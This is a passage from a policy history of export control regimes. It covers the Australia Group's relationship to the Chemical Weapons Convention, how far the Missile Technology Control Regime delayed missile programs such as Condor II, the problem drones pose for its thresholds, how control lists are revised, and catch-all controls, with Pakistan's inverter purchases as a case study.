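The objection was still unresolved on 6 August 1992, the day before the negotiations were due to end, when the Australian ambassador Paul O'Sullivan made a statement on behalf of the group's 22 member states. He was then presiding over the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the convention. The Conference's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992) records his statement. O'Sullivan described the group as informal consultations that its members had begun because no global agreement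 on export controls existed. He said the members undertook to review their controls in the light of how the convention was implemented, "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied with their obligations.

This is the best evidence that the members once presented the group as an interim measure, but their undertaking was heavily qualified. The members promised a review for a stated purpose but did not guarantee its result. The undertaking covered only states in full compliance, did not settle who would judge compliance, and set no date.

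The members soon described their promise in weaker terms. In November 1992, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the group would review its work "to ensure consistency" with the convention, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard, 1992). He did not mention removing them. In December the group agreed that it had a continuing role in support of the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The convention had not yet opened for signature, so the group had no record of implementation to review.

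Some supporters of the convention still expected the controls to end. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a September 1993 editorial in a bulletin devoted to the convention, called the group "only a stop-gap" and urged it to plan how it would keep its promise. The editorial argued that governments could monitor the trade without inhibiting it if the convention created enough confidence that no party was seeking chemical weapons. It also warned that even fully compliant states would see the group as discriminatory, since almost all of its 25 members were then Western.

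In December 1993, Australia Group participants adopted ways to speed up licensing for legitimate trade. They reaffirmed the 1992 undertaking a year later, and in October 1996 they outlined changes to their export laws. According to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they said then that national controls would be fully consistent with the convention when it took effect for each country. But they did not lift the controls for compliant parties as a class. In June 2002, five years after the convention took effect, they agreed on tougher controls, partly to keep materials from terrorists.

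Members base their legal defence of the controls on Article I, which forbids parties to help anyone in any way to make chemical weapons. The Australia Group (1994) argued that a government can't meet this obligation without licensing exports. On this view, the controls are also consistent with Article XI, because they target only trade that the convention already prohibits. The group adds that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion, though outsiders cannot check how narrowly they apply that test.

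Members also had reason to doubt that joining the convention would prove a country's good faith. In the session at which O'Sullivan spoke, the British ambassador called the terms for inspecting suspect sites the absolute minimum Britain could accept, and the Canadian ambassador regretted the delays and restrictions that inspectors would face. Later events justified some of this doubt. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but in May 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported a significant discovery of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had never declared.

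A critic could reply that Syria's conduct justifies refusing sales to Syria, but not requiring licences for sales to every other treaty party. However, officials often find out about a suspicious buyer from the licence application itself, and a buyer in a country with a good record may be acting for someone elsewhere. These are reasonable arguments for continuing to screen orders from treaty parties, but they don't show that the screening has to be equally strict for all of them, and the 1992 undertaking gave compliant states grounds to expect easier treatment. On a strict reading, the members may have kept their word, since they did review their measures. But they gave up the review's stated aim, and had largely done so before the convention took effect.

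The disagreement continued for years. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders notes in The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, his introduction to a 2024 collection of essays, that many developing countries in the 1990s and 2000s regarded the group's activities as incompatible with disarmament. The broader complaint that supplier regimes discriminate against outsiders has outlasted the argument over this one article of the convention.

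### Which kind of stopgap it became

The Australia Group showed little sign of winding down when it met in Paris in June 2026. Participants updated their control lists in response to what they called a changing threat landscape, according to the group. They also discussed technologies such as artificial intelligence, agreed to do more to reach countries outside the group, and welcomed Albania and Montenegro, the first new adherents in ten years.

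Full membership has almost stopped growing. The group had 30 members in 1996 and 42 in 2018, when India joined, but Mexico is the only other country to have joined since 2007. Its control lists are used much more widely. Brockmann notes that most countries that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of the lists, often by adopting the EU's dual-use list, which incorporates them.

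The Australia Group also has close relations with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Two OPCW officials spoke at the group's 2026 meeting, one on Syria and one on the OPCW's technical centre, and participants repeated their support for the OPCW's work. The group offers support to any state that needs help carrying out the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

Participants at the meeting also renewed a call, first made in 2025, for all countries to strictly control exports of chloropicrin, a farm fumigant that armies used as a choking agent in the First World War. They expressed grave concern at its alleged use against Ukraine. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, but the convention requires end-use certificates only for sales to non-parties, and Russia is a party. The October 2025 edition of the group's precursor list does not include chloropicrin either, probably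 because it is a weapon itself and not an ingredient of one.

National law can fill this gap. Australia, for example, requires permission to export any scheduled chemical, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention Information for Importers and Exporters of Chemicals* (2014), a guide from the country's safeguards office, ASNO. But a seller in a country without such a law could ship chloropicrin to Russia without a certificate under the treaty or a licence under the group's list. The only international restraint would be the general duty to ensure that the chemical goes to permitted uses.

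All this fits the view that the group is a permanent supplement to the convention. The convention outlawed the weapons themselves, required their destruction and sent inspectors, none of which a supplier regime could do. It left most of the screening of trade between parties to national governments, and it has no list of production equipment. The group kept doing that work and expanded it. O'Sullivan presented the group as a bridge in 1992, and perhaps some members then intended it to be one, but that description does not match what they did.

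The evidence on chemical weapons also counts against the idea that export controls substitute for treaties. The Australia Group's members worked for the convention and signed it when it opened for signature. The lawyer Timothy McCormack recalls that the talks had stagnated so badly that many people expected them to fail. At the signing ceremony, several speakers singled out Australia, the group's founder and chair, for an initiative in early 1992 that helped to conclude the talks.

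A subtler version of the charge would be that governments with export controls to fall back on were willing to accept a weaker treaty. Britain and Canada did accept inspection terms they thought too weak. But in Geneva they said they did so because holding out might mean losing the treaty altogether, and neither mentioned export controls as a fallback. No one can know how hard suppliers would have pushed without the group. The end of the Cold War probably did more than any export policy to make the convention possible.

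The biological side is less clear. The Biological Weapons Convention was already in force when the group took up pathogens, but it had no inspectors, and in the 1990s its parties tried to negotiate a verification protocol. The group's new controls became a major dispute in the talks, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Washington had other objections too, so the export dispute was at most one cause. Still, the controls made the protocol harder to negotiate, although the group's chemical controls had coexisted with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Twenty-five years later, there is still no biological weapons treaty with inspectors, and export licensing remains one of the few practical checks on the spread of these weapons.

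## How much the Missile Technology Control Regime delayed missile programs

Missiles should be a favorable test of whether refusing exports delays a weapons program. In a 2004 speech, *Complementary or Competitive?*, Richard Speier explained that a missile can contain hundreds of thousands of components, which all have to work the first time, under extreme heat and vibration and often after long storage. Exporters can therefore delay a program by withholding enough of the difficult parts. Speier was a Pentagon official who spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and run the MTCR, so he was hardly neutral about it, but his engineering point is sound.

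### Four years of bargaining among allies

According to Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994), several events between 1978 and 1981 alarmed American officials. South Korea tested a ballistic missile, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, India tested a satellite launcher, and a West German firm tested a rocket in Libya. The new missile programs depended on parts, machinery and know-how from a few industrial countries, and much of this had civilian uses. Bowen's history of the regime's first decade, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), quotes a warning in a US government report for 1980 that a buyer could acquire American missile technology one component at a time through ordinary commercial licences.

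In November 1982 the Reagan administration directed agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and to seek matching controls from other suppliers. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, his history of the talks, Speier (1995) writes that the American effort to win over the other six G7 governments (Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany) began in the same period. The seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987, almost four and a half years after the directive.

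The largest obstacle to agreement seems to have been civilian space rockets. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead, so the Americans wanted identical controls on both. Speier recalled that the other governments found this very hard to accept, and an American official told Bowen that persuading them all took about 18 months. European countries shipped parts for their joint space launcher across borders for assembly, and they did not want licensing rules to interfere.

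The US government was also divided. A State Department official who worked on the plan from the beginning describes the quarrel in *MTCR* (2018), a memoir posted online. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, wanted a strict treaty modelled on the NPT. The allies refused a treaty but were more open to a suppliers' group. Developing countries already resented the NPT and would resent a missile treaty too. The allies were also tired of Perle's pressure in CoCom and did not want to give him another forum for it. The memoir should be read with some care because its author left before the deal and wrongly places it after Reagan's presidency. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American policy on the regime, warns in a foreword to Speier's history that it reflects a dislike of the State Department. Still, two officials from rival departments both remembered space rockets as a major difficulty.

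If the memoir is right about the treaty, the seven chose a supplier regime because the allies would not accept any treaty, not because a regime was faster.

The seven also left out the Soviet Union, which then sold more complete missiles than anyone else. American officials said they planned to settle the rules with close allies first and invite others later. Bowen thinks the more likely reason is that they expected Moscow to be hostile, because it earned money and influence from missile sales.

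### What the rules restrict

The MTCR's control list has two categories.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kg for 300 km; major subsystems such as stages, engines and guidance sets; plants for making them | Mostly dual-use parts and materials, such as propellants, structural materials and flight instruments |
| Normal rule | Strong presumption of denial | Each government decides case by case |
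| Stricter rule | No exports of production plants | Since 1993, strong presumption of denial if the buyer intends the item for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

A "strong presumption of denial" means a government should refuse the export except on rare occasions. If it approves a Category I sale, it must take responsibility for how the buyer uses the item and cannot rely on the buyer's promise alone.

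The negotiators judged that a fairly crude nuclear warhead would weigh 500 kg and that a missile would have to travel 300 km in the smallest regions where a nuclear war might happen. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, writing in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* for the regime's twentieth anniversary, points out that a country's first warhead would more likely weigh about 1,000 kg, so the threshold was cautious. Speier argued that a clear engineering line was more important than the exact numbers, because seven governments could use it to reach the same answer about a given rocket.

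Deciding whether a missile crosses the threshold takes some calculation, because a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. In the early 1990s, China sold Pakistan technology for the M-11, which had an advertised range of 280 km, and maintained that the missile fell below the threshold. The Americans replied that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km while still carrying more than 500 kg. In October 1994 China accepted the American method, under which a missile crosses the threshold if it has enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range and payload its maker advertises.

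By the same reasoning, the Soviet Scud-B also counts as a Category I missile. Its stated range is about 280 km, but that is with a warhead of nearly a tonne. Speier (1997) told senators in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* that Category I includes Scuds. But Karp (2012) says in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that the negotiators had given up on stopping the spread of Scuds before they announced the regime, because about a dozen countries already had them. The rules also did not bind the Soviet Union, which sold the missiles.

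The threshold made less sense for chemical and biological weapons, which can fit on much smaller rockets. In January 1993, participating states therefore extended the guidelines to missiles of any range or payload if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends them for such weapons. This closed a gap but made the controls somewhat less consistent, because a buyer's intentions can't be calculated the way a rocket's range can.

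### What would count as delay

A delay is the time between when a program would have reached some capability if suppliers had kept selling and when it actually did. Historians can only estimate the first date, and their estimate depends on the program's other problems at the time. If a government runs out of money in the same year that its suppliers stop selling, the refused exports may not have delayed its program.

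The best evidence of delay would be a program's internal records showing, for example, that a foreign government refused to license the export of a guidance set and that the engineers who had ordered it then spent three years building a worse one. Such records seldom become public, and the regime's members keep their discussions confidential. A weaker method is to compare programs that bought what they needed before suppliers tightened their controls with programs that started too late to do so. Researchers can also check whether a program stalled on the parts that suppliers were withholding.

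Supporters most often cite cancelled programs as evidence, but governments cancel weapons for many reasons. Knox (2017) compiled data on the ballistic missiles that every country held in May 2017 and concluded that the regime had slowed their spread. However, the Cold War ended within a few years of the regime's founding, so the two effects are hard to separate in a worldwide trend.

If the regime's controls delayed missile programs, the effect should be small in the late 1980s and larger in the 1990s, because export denial did not begin in earnest when the regime was announced in April 1987. In January 1989 a Pentagon official complained that he had spent two years trying to get the Commerce Department to control machines for mixing rocket propellant. When participating states compared their national lists, around 1990, they found that they were not controlling the same items and had never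 defined the "production facilities" they had promised not to export. Bowen judges that they had fixed most of these problems by January 1993.

### Condor II

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq jointly developed the Condor II in the 1980s, a two-stage missile meant to carry 500 kg about 1,000 km. Supporters of the MTCR treat the program's end as the regime's greatest success. NTI's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010) quotes two former US intelligence analysts to this effect. One of them, Robert Walpole, told the Senate in 1999 that American efforts and the regime had "put a stop to the program".

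Argentina started with a smaller rocket, the Condor I, and hired the West German firm MBB in 1979 to develop it. After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, its air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. Egypt and Iraq wanted one that could reach Israel. According to NTI's *Argentina Missile Overview*, Iraq agreed to pay more than $3 billion, just over three-quarters of the cost. Egypt used its good relations with Washington to act as middleman, while Argentina hosted the work and brought in its European suppliers. About twenty West European firms and more than 150 engineers took part. SNIA-BPD of Italy supplied motors, Sagem of France worked on guidance and MAN of West Germany provided launchers. American intelligence reported in July 1988 that Egypt and Iraq would each get 200 missiles.

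Suppliers began denying exports late in the project. Argentina finished the factory, near Córdoba, in 1986, before the regime existed, so the ban on exporting production plants could not affect it. In the winter of 1987–88, press reports revealed that firms in several participating states were still supplying the project. Firms in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined, were supplying it too. By 1989 Argentina was shipping missile frames to Egypt, and by 1990 it had built five prototypes.

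The missile never flew, however, and its guidance system still did not work when the program ended. Guidance sets are a Category I item, and foreign firms were supposed to provide the expertise, so export denials may well have contributed to the guidance failure. But neither Bowen nor NTI identifies a refused licence that caused it, and a test with a dummy missile had exposed serious technical problems in 1988, when controls were still loose.

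Criminal law probably did more immediate damage to the Condor II missile project than licensing did. American investigators had been looking into the project since 1986. In June 1988 they stopped a scheme in which Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket scientist in California, was buying restricted materials for Egypt. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed the defence minister who had recruited Helmy, and Egypt left the project in 1989. The historian Owen Sirrs concludes that the indictment broke up the Condor II network. The United States could have prosecuted Helmy under its own export law even if the MTCR had never existed.

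Iraq stopped paying at about the same time, in 1989. NTI links this to the cost of the Iran–Iraq War and low oil prices, while Sidhu says Iraq left to concentrate on its own missiles. Argentina could not replace Iraq's funding. By one estimate, finishing the missile alone would have cost it at least $6.6 billion, when prices were rising 40 percent a month and the government was $2.2 billion behind on its foreign debt.

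That debt also gave the United States leverage. When Carlos Menem, Argentina's new president, visited Washington in September 1989, American officials told him that his country risked losing credits if it continued the missile program. Menem wanted closer relations with the West. He overruled the air force, which had kept control of the project after civilian rule returned in 1983 and opposed giving way, and in 1990 he told President Bush that Argentina had deactivated the program. Over the next three years Argentina shipped missile components abroad for destruction. It joined the MTCR in 1993 and gained access to American computers, nuclear technology and guidance equipment for aircraft. That September, the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina had handed over the last "missing" parts and wanted the right to buy more sensitive technology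 in return. Raúl Alfonsín, Menem's predecessor, later called the cancellation a useless gesture to please Washington.

The loss of Iraq's money was probably enough to stop Condor II, while export denial by itself probably was not. Bowen attributes the program's end largely to the technology embargo and American diplomatic pressure, but the order of events suggests that he gives the embargo too much credit. Even if European firms had kept selling freely, Argentina would have lost Iraq's money during an economic crisis, and the program would almost certainly have stalled. If Iraq had kept paying while the Europeans tightened their controls, the partners might have needed several more years to solve the guidance problem, but they could have kept trying. Iraq may have left partly because the project looked slow, in which case denial contributed indirectly. American pressure best explains why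 Argentina destroyed the missiles instead of storing them.

The MTCR still contributed to that pressure. At their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988, its participants agreed on the need to restrain Condor II. Exposure of the European suppliers also embarrassed Italy and West Germany into improving their export laws, and Washington could offer Argentina participation in the regime in return for good behavior.

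The failure of Condor II had practical value, whoever deserves the credit for it. Iraq fought the 1991 Gulf War with modified Scuds, and Michael Hardin, an analyst whom NTI quotes, said that Condor II would have been harder to detect and intercept.

### Brazil, South Africa, Iran and North Korea

Brazil offers better evidence of delay, because its government kept trying to build the VLS, a satellite launcher, while suppliers obstructed it. Brazil had earlier used civilian rocket technology for missiles and had sold weapons to Iraq and Iran, so the United States persuaded France not to provide engine technology. Bowen reports that the embargo had almost halted work on the VLS by 1993, even though Brazil reportedly obtained some guidance technology on the black market. Brazil gave up its long-range missile projects, joined the MTCR in 1995 and was allowed to keep the VLS. But launches failed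 in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 a rocket exploded on the ground, killing 21 people. The VLS never reached orbit, and its lack of foreign technology was plainly not the only reason.

South Africa is weaker evidence that the MTCR delayed missile programs. The United States imposed sanctions on South Africa's state arms company for receiving rocket technology from Israel, and the South African government ended its space launcher program in 1993. The government said that the launcher would not make money, an argument the United States had also been pressing, and that ending the program would open the way to joining the MTCR and buying other technology. Nothing in this suggests that engineers were held up by a missing part. The government decided that the program was not worth continuing, at a time when it was also negotiating the end of apartheid.

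Bowen cites Karp's observation that in the mid-1990s Iran and North Korea, which did not want to join any agreement, were still working with technology from the Scud and a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, as was Iraq. Only Brazil, India and Israel had moved beyond it, and all three had bought Western technology for years before the embargo. This is the best comparative evidence that denial caused delay, but it is not conclusive because those three countries also had stronger industries.

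The advantage did not last. In 1998 North Korea and Iran launched longer-range missiles. Carnegie Moscow Center (2001) wrote that these launches dramatically demonstrated that the regime was inadequate. North Korea had also become a seller and supplied Iran.

In 1995 a US intelligence estimate predicted that for the next 15 years no country besides the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the contiguous United States. The prediction relied partly on the MTCR remaining a "substantial barrier". A review panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said that this put too much weight on a voluntary arrangement, and in 1997 Speier told senators that Russia's missile exports had invalidated the estimate's assumptions. But the prediction came true. North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until July 2017. Its poverty and the difficulty of the engineering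 must account for some of that time, and no one has shown how much the export controls added.

### Why assessments of the regime differ

Bowen wrote in 1997 that the MTCR had slowed missile proliferation "dramatically". Ten years later, Sidhu called its achievements against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "minimal at best". They disagree less than these quotes suggest. Bowen, writing before the launches of 1998, asks whether missiles became harder and more expensive to build. Sidhu applies a much harder test, whether the regime limited the spread of the weapons that missiles carry. He accepts that the technology embargo contributed in the strongest cases, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, but thinks domestic politics and reduced regional tensions mattered at least as much. The evidence on Condor II and South Africa supports his view.

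Sidhu and Bowen disagree mainly about the countries that continued their missile programs. Sidhu writes that even the regime's most ardent supporters concede that it did not significantly slow India, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Yet Bowen, a supporter, thought India's program would have been much further along without the embargo, though he does not say how many years it lost. Sidhu cites the missiles that Israel, India and Pakistan tested between 1987 and 1989, partly in defiance of the new regime. Those tests are poor evidence against it, since a missile that flew in 1988 used technology acquired well before then. Sidhu's stronger point is that Indian officials used the embargo to justify developing missile components at home. Denying technology may therefore have won domestic programs some political support even as it made their work harder.

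Karp takes a middle position and credits both the MTCR and the end of the Cold War for the decline in missile programs. He counts roughly a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and only four in 2012. He also argues that most of the countries that gave up their programs were technically able to continue, but stopped because missiles had become disreputable and MTCR membership had become attractive. If he is right, the regime's main effect was political. Withholding parts had a smaller effect, and the delay it caused mattered most in the countries that refused to give up.

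Governments did not use the time to negotiate a missile treaty. Canada proposed one in the mid-1990s that would have banned ballistic missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 km, but by 1995 the regime's participants had reportedly agreed to reject such proposals. China was very unlikely to accept a ban, since most of its missiles fell in that range, and India and Pakistan would probably have refused as well. In 2002 many governments adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding promise of restraint that includes annual declarations and advance notice of launches. It had 134 signatories ten years later, but it does not forbid anyone to own missiles and does not cover cruise missiles.

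### Drones and the threshold

The 1987 rules treat a large drone as a kind of missile, because a reconnaissance drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km could carry a warhead instead. They do not cover piloted aircraft. When the rules were announced, an American official said that such aircraft were slower than missiles and less able to deliver nuclear weapons by surprise, and that there was no feasible way to control a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. China has long called this a double standard, since it exported missiles while the United States and its allies exported fighter planes that could carry the same bombs.

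Drones have made the distinction harder to defend. The American MQ-9 Reaper is well over the threshold, so exporting it faces the same presumption of denial as a ballistic missile, although it is slow and reusable, much like a light aircraft. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers, can fly well over 1,000 km but carries a warhead of only about 50 kg. It is too small to trade range for a 500 kg payload, so it stays outside Category I. The threshold was designed to catch missiles that could carry a crude nuclear warhead, not cheap drones with conventional explosives.

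The United States has responded by loosening the rule for its own exports. After failing to persuade the other participants to change it, the first Trump administration announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 km/h as Category II items. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to consider Category I exports to close partners. That September the State Department said it would review sales of large military drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

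There is a reasonable case for the American reinterpretation of the regime's guidelines to allow sales of large drones. Buyers who were refused an American drone could often get a Chinese one, and the Reaper is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. But the guidelines still put large drones in Category I, and any other participant can now reinterpret them for a product it wants to sell. Speier warned in 2004, when the United States was considering exceptions for missile defence rockets, that once governments had blurred this line, they would find it hard to agree on another.

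## Control lists, their gaps and catch-all controls

The MTCR's trouble with drones comes from a weakness that all control lists share. An official can refuse an export only if the exporter needs a licence, and that usually depends on whether the item matches a description on a list. Governments take a year or more to change a description, while buyers can read the current one at any time. Suppliers may therefore agree on controls quickly and enforce them, yet still miss the items a weapons program needs. The usual remedy is a catch-all control, which can apply to any item, listed or not, depending on what the buyer intends to do with it.

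### How an item gets onto a list

Only a participating state can propose a change to a control list, though the idea may come from a licensing officer, an intelligence agency or a company. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes the process in most detail for the Wassenaar Arrangement, which considers about 60 proposals a year. The proposing government fills in a form with thirteen sections, which cover the current and proposed wording, the technical justification, whether suppliers outside the Arrangement sell the item, and whether governments can realistically control it. The other governments receive the form in March. Their experts meet in June to record each state's position, bargain over the wording during the summer, and meet again in the autumn. If no state objects, the annual plenary meeting adopts the change. By custom, governments withdraw and rewrite a proposal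 that has failed for three years.

Much of the bargaining is about thresholds. An entry has to cover what a weapons program would buy without burdening ordinary trade, and companies have to be able to tell whether their products match it. This proved hard for computers. CoCom, the Cold War body, eventually defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance", a measure that no company used, so manufacturers had to make new measurements to find out whether they needed a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement inherited the definition. In the 1990s a new threshold took about two years to get from proposal to national law, and computer performance was likely to double in that time, so negotiators had to guess where the market would be. Then engineers learned to link ordinary computers into powerful networks, and limits on single machines lost most of their effect.

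The other regimes change their lists less often. The Australia Group and the MTCR each consider at most about a dozen proposals a year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group left its lists largely unchanged for decades, until a 2010–2013 review when it considered about 120 proposals and approved 54.

After a control regime agrees on a change, each government has to change its own rules. The United States took about seven months to adopt the Australia Group's decisions of October 2001 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations*, 2002) and eighteen months to adopt the first Wassenaar list (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items*, 1998). Evans says the whole process, from proposal to national law, takes a year or more, and often much longer. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus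 One Strategy* says that adding a new technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and that any one government can veto it.

Control lists also tend to be based on what weapons programs have already sought. Evans notes that the Australia Group could control far more chemicals than it does, but has chosen to concentrate on those that such programs have used or tried to buy. This keeps the list short, which is good for trade, but the first program to try a new chemical is unlikely to need a licence for it.

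### Buying just below the threshold

Buyers can avoid a control by ordering equipment just below its threshold. The Australia Group's entry for reactor vessels starts at 100 litres, for example, so a program that can manage with several 90-litre vessels can order them without lying about their size. The equipment may be slightly worse, but no licensing officer will examine the order.

The UN Panel of Experts on Iran (2014), which monitored sanctions on the country, reported on more than two dozen suspected violations. Most involved attempts to buy dual-use items, and most of those items fell below the control thresholds. A later panel report, summarised in Iran Watch's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*, described front companies, false statements about end use and, again, buyers looking for goods just under the limits.

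The thresholds may still have made procurement harder for Iran in these cases. Its buyers may have settled for lesser goods because they could no longer get the listed ones. But the panel also found that authorities were finding it increasingly hard to connect such goods to a prohibited use.

### Pakistan's inverters

In the late 1970s Pakistan was buying inverters, which no control list covered. An inverter changes the frequency of an electricity supply, and the frequency sets the speed of a motor. A two-pole motor turns at about 3,000 revolutions per minute on an ordinary 50 Hz supply and at about 60,000 on a 1,000 Hz supply. The Washington Institute notes that the spinning industry uses inverters. With the right specifications, they can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

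In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted inverters from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, the British arm of an American company, for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials had reasons to suspect that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but they saw no way under British law to stop the sale and let it go ahead. In March 1978, after Pakistan had asked Emerson for more, they admitted this in a paper for the State Department and asked whether Washington thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list covered inverters. Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, replied that they might fall within the spirit of the list if not the letter. The list was for specifically nuclear equipment, and textile mills could use inverters too.

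Emerson had a contract for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million and refused to abandon it, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office file. Frank Allaun, an MP, had warned the Department of Trade about the sale. When he raised it in Parliament in July 1978, the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, replied that the firm would have needed a licence only if the goods had been on the control order (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W*, 1978). A consignment that Allaun later said was a third of the order left Tilbury in August.

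Emerson argued that a ban would cost British jobs and achieve little. In *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), it pointed out that Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier contract, engineers trained to maintain them, and enough design information for an ordinary electronics firm to make copies. Emerson wanted the sale, but the Foreign Office also accepted that Pakistan had the technology to make inverters, and thought that delaying the program might be the best available outcome, according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023). A Department of Trade official who doubted that export controls would work agreed to them that October because he saw no other practicable way to stop the shipment.

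Ministers decided to require a licence for the inverters and then to refuse it. From 9 November 1978, anyone exporting an inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 Hz needed a licence, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). This control still left a gap, because a 590 Hz inverter fell outside it but would run the same motor less than 2 percent slower than a 600 Hz one.

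*Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) records worries that a British ban would do little if Pakistan took the order to another country, and would also hand Emerson's business to a competitor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had stopped meeting, so Britain sorted possible suppliers into groups and approached governments separately. Stewart lists the first group, countries thought to make suitable inverters, as the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. The second group, countries that might make them, included Canada, Japan, Sweden and Italy. Britain did not approach a third group, countries that could probably learn to make them, which included the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan itself.

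The replies to Britain and to a parallel American campaign were mostly friendly, but not all led to controls. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reports that a West German diplomat considered his country's controls more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. Sweden worried that goods not on the trigger list would be difficult to control. Washington sent various governments about 300 diplomatic protests and requests over the next three years, and needed several to persuade West Germany to stop exporting inverters.

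The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed in 1981 that the resulting controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment program by two years. That is possible, but the agency had helped run the campaign it was judging. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might still get the main parts it lacked. Pakistan's buyers also adapted. In July 1980 two Pakistani officials took a list of inverter parts to Montreal, according to *Pak N-chief smuggled devices from Canada*, a report in the Indian newspaper DNA that draws on court records. Two small electrical shops bought the parts from manufacturers, and the parts went to Pakistan through the Middle East. Building inverters from parts was presumably slower than buying them complete, so the controls probably had some effect.

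In a working suppliers' group, Britain could have warned everyone at once and proposed a single description of the item. Instead, as Stewart reports, countries adopted controls slowly and unevenly. In 1981 Britain proposed joint controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, citing its wider membership and its basis in the NPT, but the committee's narrow mandate limited what it could adopt. Britain had let the 1976 order through because officials lacked the legal power to stop an unlisted item, even though they already suspected it. The lack of a forum does not explain that gap in British law, or why Britain then took until November 1978 to change its own list.

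### Catch-all controls and their triggers

A catch-all control supplies that power. If Britain had had one in 1976, officials could have told Emerson that the inverters might be for a nuclear weapons program, and the firm would then have needed a licence. Nilsson (2000), in *"Catch All" Controls*, a talk by a US Commerce Department official, explains that the control applies to the end use or the end user, whatever the equipment's capabilities. It also matters who has to know or suspect something about that use or user before the rule applies.

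| Trigger | United States, as Nilsson described it | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter has been informed by the government | Licence required | Licence required in every member state |
| The exporter knows | Licence required; "knows" includes having reason to believe | Exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence |
| The exporter suspects | No separate trigger, but "reason to believe" covers much of the same ground | Licence required only if the member state has adopted this rule |

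The EU's current catch-all rule is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021). It covers unlisted dual-use items that are or may be intended, even in part, for work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or missiles that can deliver them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts for military goods exported from the EU without permission. A government that imposes a licence requirement under the article must tell its customs service and, unless the case is too sensitive, the other member states. The regulation's rules on checking other member states' refusals also cover unlisted items, which goes further than the Australia Group's no-undercut rule.

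### From American rules to the regimes

The United States introduced a catch-all for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. It widened the control after finding that Iraq had used low-level, unlisted goods in its chemical, biological and missile programs. President George H. W. Bush announced the wider version, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, on 13 December 1990, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. With the Cold War over, Washington was also removing goods from its lists, and the individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Nilsson presents the catch-all as a way to balance that relaxation.

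Germany added a catch-all control to its law in the reforms that followed the Rabta scandal. The EU then included one in its first common dual-use regulation, which the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021) dates to December 1994.

The United States and the EU had catch-all laws before the supplier regimes adopted such controls. The Australia Group was the first regime to do so, in 2002, as SIPRI notes, and the MTCR made a catch-all compulsory for its participants in 2003. The regimes made these controls a commitment between participating states.

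Japan strengthened its catch-all controls from 9 October 2025 because investigators had found that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had been used to make conventional weapons for Russia's war against Ukraine. Japan had already banned many direct exports to Russia, so the remaining danger was diversion through other countries. According to the trade ministry's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (METI, 2025), exporters of certain high-risk unlisted goods, such as machine tools, integrated circuits and aircraft parts, must now apply for a licence if they confirm that the goods are for conventional weapons or if the buyer's background gives cause for concern. The ministry can also notify an exporter that a sale to one of 27 trusted countries, including the United States and Germany, needs a licence. Previously, a buyer could have avoided the catch-all controls by using a front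 company in one of those countries.

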